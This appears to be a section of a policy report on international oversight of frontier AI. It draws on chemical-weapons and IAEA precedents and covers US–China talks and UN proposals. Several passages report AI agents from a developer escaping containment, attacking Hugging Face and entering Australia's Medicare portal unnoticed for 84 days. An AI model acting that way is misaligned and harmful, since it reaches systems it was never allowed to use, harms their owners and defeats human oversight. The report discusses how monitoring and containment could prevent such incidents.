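British chemical law could be a model for how to treat smaller AI developers. It has three levels of control, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, are open to inspection. Many smaller users of listed chemicals only supply figures for a national total. Almost anyone who wants to make, keep or use the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, in any amount needs a licence. In 2025, 11 organisations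 received one for pharmaceutical, medical or research work.

An AI agency could similarly focus its inspections on the largest training runs, collect only national totals for medium-sized ones, and ask states to license certain dangerous models of any size, such as those specially trained to design pathogens. The draft superintelligence treaty would also let the agency's head lower the compute threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last up to 30 days unless the council extended it. This would help if a new training method made smaller runs dangerous.

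Licences won't stop a small developer who ignores them. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin that laboratories have been able to synthesise since the 1990s. The OPCW says that any use of a toxic chemical to kill is illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whatever the chemical's origin. But inspectors who visit factories that produce hundreds of tonnes will not find a laboratory that makes a few milligrams.

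The same is true of someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model on a rented computer. National police can investigate after a crime, and cloud companies can report suspicious customers, but an international inspector can add almost nothing. An agency that reaches only eleven companies is therefore useful as long as the most dangerous abilities require large training runs. If training becomes as cheap as MIRI's estimates imply, the objection about private actors will be largely correct within a few years.

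## Would the major powers accept such an agency, and who would enforce its findings?

The IAEA can establish that a state has broken the rules, but any real punishment has to come from the UN Security Council or from individual states. An AI agency built the same way could have excellent inspectors and still depend on how the United States and China responded to its findings.

### Iran, from discovery to war

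In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited the next year and uncovered work that Iran had concealed for about 18 years. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation.

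The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to a deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, cut its stocks and admit more inspectors, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. Miles Brundage (2025) explains in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the deal aimed for a breakout time of around a year, meaning that Iran would need about that long to get a bomb once it had decided to build one.

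The deal also contained a way round the veto. If one of the powers complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China called the move invalid, which shows that a treaty can stop a great power from blocking sanctions but can't make it apply them.

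By then the deal had largely collapsed. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. As Wasil recounts, the first Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and allowed too little inspection. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency counts as a significant quantity.

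On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained the uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board postponed reporting the breach to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), and reported it only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* lists Russia, China and Niger as the three opponents. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

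The strikes also left inspectors without most of the information they had before. The IAEA could previously state Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram. It now believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, which would be almost five significant quantities, but it can't check. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, according to an IAEA statement (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, an interim agreement between the United States and Iran raised hopes of inspections, but Tehran then said they would have to wait for a final deal (ABC 10 News San Diego, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

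At an IAEA Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran has its own reasons to keep inspectors out, but any government might hesitate to tell an agency where its most valuable data centres are if other members might bomb them.

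### North Korea and Syria

In 1992 IAEA laboratories analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, but suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. The next year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

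That agreement broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, just after North Korea tested its first bomb.

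When North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it kept the reactor, plutonium and expertise it had acquired as a member. A state that left an AI treaty could keep its chips and every model it had trained, and a three-month notice period would give it about enough time for one large training run. The treaty could require chips bought under its terms to stay under inspection after a withdrawal. If the departing government expelled the inspectors, the remaining members would still need a way to enforce that requirement, but they could at least stop sending it new chips and spare parts.

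In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, the UN Security Council threatened measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later concluded that the Syrian government had used them. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that November Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, which ended their investigation.

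The OPCW's members found a partial way around this. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its new team also blamed the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. That was a mild penalty for chemical attacks, but the evidence is on record for courts and later governments to use. An AI agency should similarly be able to investigate and publish its findings without the Security Council's permission.

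Even that may not be enough when the suspect is a great power. Wasil points out that the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

### What trusted inspectors can still do

Brundage, who also led the work on levels of AI audit, supports an IAEA for AI. He thinks it would need access to large data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA largely has both, he wrote in June 2025, and nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". (Iran's mission to the agency does dispute the Board's resolutions, which it calls legally flawed, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"*.)

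Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see that Iran was enriching uranium on a large scale, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. In AI, it may be feasible to monitor the ten largest data centres but very hard to monitor the largest thousand. It may be harder still to know whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Brundage thinks the breakout time for some dangerous changes could be hours or even seconds, though he says nobody knows yet. Diplomats couldn't respond that fast, so data centres would need built-in safeguards against such changes.

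For slower violations, inspectors can deter a state even if nobody punishes it, because the other members can stop complying too. Suppose that cheating gains a state an advantage worth *a* each month until inspectors discover it, that the agreement is worth *b* a month to the same state, and that discovery would end the agreement. The state does better by complying if

a × months until discovery < b × months the agreement would otherwise have continued

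Suppose *a* is three times *b*, and the agreement would have continued for another five years. If inspectors need six months to discover the cheating, the cheater gains 18*b* and loses 60*b*, so it ends up worse off. If they need two years, it gains 72*b* and ends up better off. Faster detection makes the agreement more stable, even without a court or army to enforce it.

A state has more reason to cheat if it thinks that one side will soon win the race for good. If it has only a year of the agreement left to lose, six months of cheating gains it 18*b* and costs it 12*b*. An agreement on AI would therefore be easiest to keep while superintelligence still seems some way off. A government that sees little danger in AI gives *b* a low value and may not join at all.

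This kind of deterrence matters most for the United States and China, because nobody else can do much to punish them. Both can veto Security Council sanctions. Other countries could refuse to sell chips to a violator, but that would be unlikely to deter the United States, whose own rules decide who may buy most advanced chips. Threats to sabotage a rival's data centres risk war.

### Why the major powers might agree

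The clearest common interest is preventing accidents. Brundage argues that hardly anyone wants an AI agent to escape from a test or help a stranger make a biological weapon, so governments may be able to agree on minimum standards and audit every large developer against them. The audits would also reassure each developer that its rivals were meeting them. The July attack on Hugging Face has made such accidents easier to imagine. The UN's scientific panel on AI called it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

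A government may also accept a limit because its rival has to accept it too, just as a company may prefer a limit that also binds its competitors. This works only if each government can check the other, so two governments that distrust each other have good reason to want inspectors.

Countries without frontier developers have more to gain from access to the technology and help defending themselves. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cites figures of 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Participants at that summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. At Colossus's price per chip, a pool of 1,000 H100s would cost about $35 million, which is cheap for an international programme.

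Such benefits would not attract the United States or China, which already have the technology. However, the United States could offer China more advanced chips on condition that they stay in inspected data centres, much as Atoms for Peace offered reactors in return for safeguards. China would get computing power it lacks, and the United States would learn how some of it was used. Both would have to compromise, because American officials want to keep China short of chips and the Chinese government wants to stop depending on American suppliers.

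### Why they might refuse

The two governments may not think AI is dangerous enough to justify inspections. Trump told the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that superintelligence, his term for AI, was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. A leader who believes that is more likely to accept a hotline than foreign inspectors.

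Military advantage is another obstacle. Nearly all the international talks avoid military AI. It was not on the agenda at Bridgetown, and the latest UN draft resolution on AI excludes it. An agency whose mandate excluded military AI would have no right to inspect a military data centre, even if the same chips could train a civilian frontier model. Exempting the armed forces makes an agreement much easier to reach, but governments could then evade it much more easily by training civilian models in military data centres.

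Some governments object to outside authority in principle. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was speaking on 23 September 2026 at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. The objection matters because the United States hosts most of the machines that an agency would inspect.

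China may suspect that any limit is meant to keep it behind, as the Soviet Union suspected of the Baruch Plan. It has some grounds for this, since the American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen to discuss AI safety and other matters. Americans worry that China would use a slowdown to catch up. A deal would probably have to both limit the size of new training runs and relax chip controls, because the limit alone would favor the country with better models, and relaxing the controls would help the country with fewer chips.

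Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union had become vulnerable to each other. The dates fit this argument, since the two came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, set up a hotline in 1963 and signed the NPT in 1968. But the treaty also required little of them, because it let both keep their weapons while stopping others from getting any. They did not limit their own long-range missiles until 1972, when neither was far ahead.

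If the same is true of AI, the two governments may not reach a serious agreement until both believe that a race could hurt them badly. The harm could come from their own developers as well as from an attack by the other side, since an AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory can damage American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones. It would be better for governments to learn this from tests and small incidents than from an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis.

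### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Twenty-two leaders signed the Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier models in September, and by 20 November, according to Global Issues, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution it proposes to the IAEA, A News reports. The United States and China had not signed at its launch. All eleven leading developers are based in those two countries, so the signatories have offered to support inspections that would mostly take place outside their own borders. Their support is still useful, since they buy the models and could share the costs of an agency.

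On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Governments used this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Balakrishnan would start with comparable testing methods and incident reports. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had endorsed a declaration supporting the idea by 23 November.

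In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for a narrower international body that would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. According to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the scientists want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. If OpenAI had kept its models disconnected in July, its agents could not have reached Hugging Face. Inspectors could check such a rule fairly easily, because they would look for cables and radio links rather than judge what a model can do. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue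 AI systems.

After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI between the United States and China and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed the dialogue in its own statement, The Express Tribune reported. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

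Much less is in writing about their November meeting in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should work together on AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official Xinhua agency. That wording does not commit China to slow development or admit inspectors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

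The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not explain what they would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement is notable because Trump has often argued against regulation. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, a critic quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Xi's aim in these summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". One test of Kuo's view is whether the two governments publish a shared definition of a serious incident, which would require little of either.

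At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The summit also issued a non-binding written call for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

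A UN committee vote in the same week showed how hard it will be to agree even on general language. The committee passed a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted for it, the Russian news agency TASS reports, and the full General Assembly was due to vote in December. The result does not reliably show how much support an AI agency would have, since the EU opposed this text but the European Commission has signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. China's own resolution on AI cooperation had much broader support in 2024, with 140 countries backing it, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

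The General Assembly also planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build political support before the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027. An informal meeting can't create an agency, but it may show whether the United States and China will support anything more specific than human control.

### What would work without a universal treaty

Several less demanding arrangements could begin with the countries that are already willing.

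| Arrangement | Who has to take part | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Experts, with some support from governments | Publish a shared account of the risks | It sees only what developers disclose |
| Incident reporting | Developers and the states where they work | Warn victims and reveal repeated failures | Developers may not notice or admit an incident |
| Common tests | A few qualified testing bodies | Let countries rely on each other's results | Developers or their governments can refuse access |
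| Market-access club | States with many customers | Make sales depend on tests and audits | It misses models that nobody sells there |
| Bilateral deal | The United States and China | Limit or monitor all the leading developers | Either side can leave, and others have no say |

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which has published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Disagreement over how dangerous AI is makes every other arrangement harder, and a panel can help reduce it. The panel would be more useful if companies had to give it records of serious incidents. But agreement on the facts doesn't guarantee action. The IPCC has assessed climate research since 1988, and emissions have continued to rise.

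Governments may accept incident reporting soon after a frightening accident. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months later, states including the Soviet Union and the United States signed an IAEA convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. The agency's emergency work can continue even when inspections stop. During the strikes on Iran in March 2026, its incident centre monitored radiation in the region, according to the IAEA (2026).

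No country has instruments that can detect from abroad that an AI agent has escaped. Australia did not learn for 84 days that OpenAI's agents had entered its Medicare portal. A reporting agreement should therefore require developers to notify every country whose systems their agents enter. The US–China channel could be part of this, but a hotline between those two governments would not have helped Australia.

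Common tests could save time as well as improve safety. If three countries review a model one after another for 30 days each, the reviews take 90 days in total, and accepting one another's results would cut that to 30. The countries would have to agree on what to test and how much access testers get, and trust one another's testers to be competent. A host state can also tell its companies to keep foreign testers out, as Britain found in September.

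A club of countries has more power to make companies comply. French president Emmanuel Macron wants companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in participating markets. By the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI industry leaders had signed the call. If a developer with $50 billion in annual sales made 30% of them in the club's countries, refusing to cooperate would cost it $15 billion in sales a year. That is ten times the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, which is 3% of annual sales for providers of general-purpose models. So the club could influence an American company without the US government's agreement.

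Carrying out the threat would also hurt the countries that make it, because their hospitals and businesses would lose a model that competitors abroad could still use. Washington might retaliate with tariffs or chip restrictions. Control over market access would not give the club leverage over a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, unless the club's conditions also cover a developer's unreleased models. The Montreal Protocol made a similar threat work by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, while giving poorer members extra time and money to comply.

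A deal between the United States and China would cover the most dangerous work while requiring only two countries to agree. But it would depend heavily on their leaders and those leaders' successors, and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal showed that a successor can abandon an agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent for starting with so few countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks, and more than 100 other states later joined. The three countries could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground nuclear tests legal and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance.

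Washington and Beijing could likewise begin by declaring every data centre above a certain size and checking each other's lists against satellite images, which can already show the largest sites and their power supplies. The lists would not reveal what the chips were computing, and an enemy could use them to choose targets. But a data centre that needs as much power as a city is hard to hide anyway, so declaring it would give away little.
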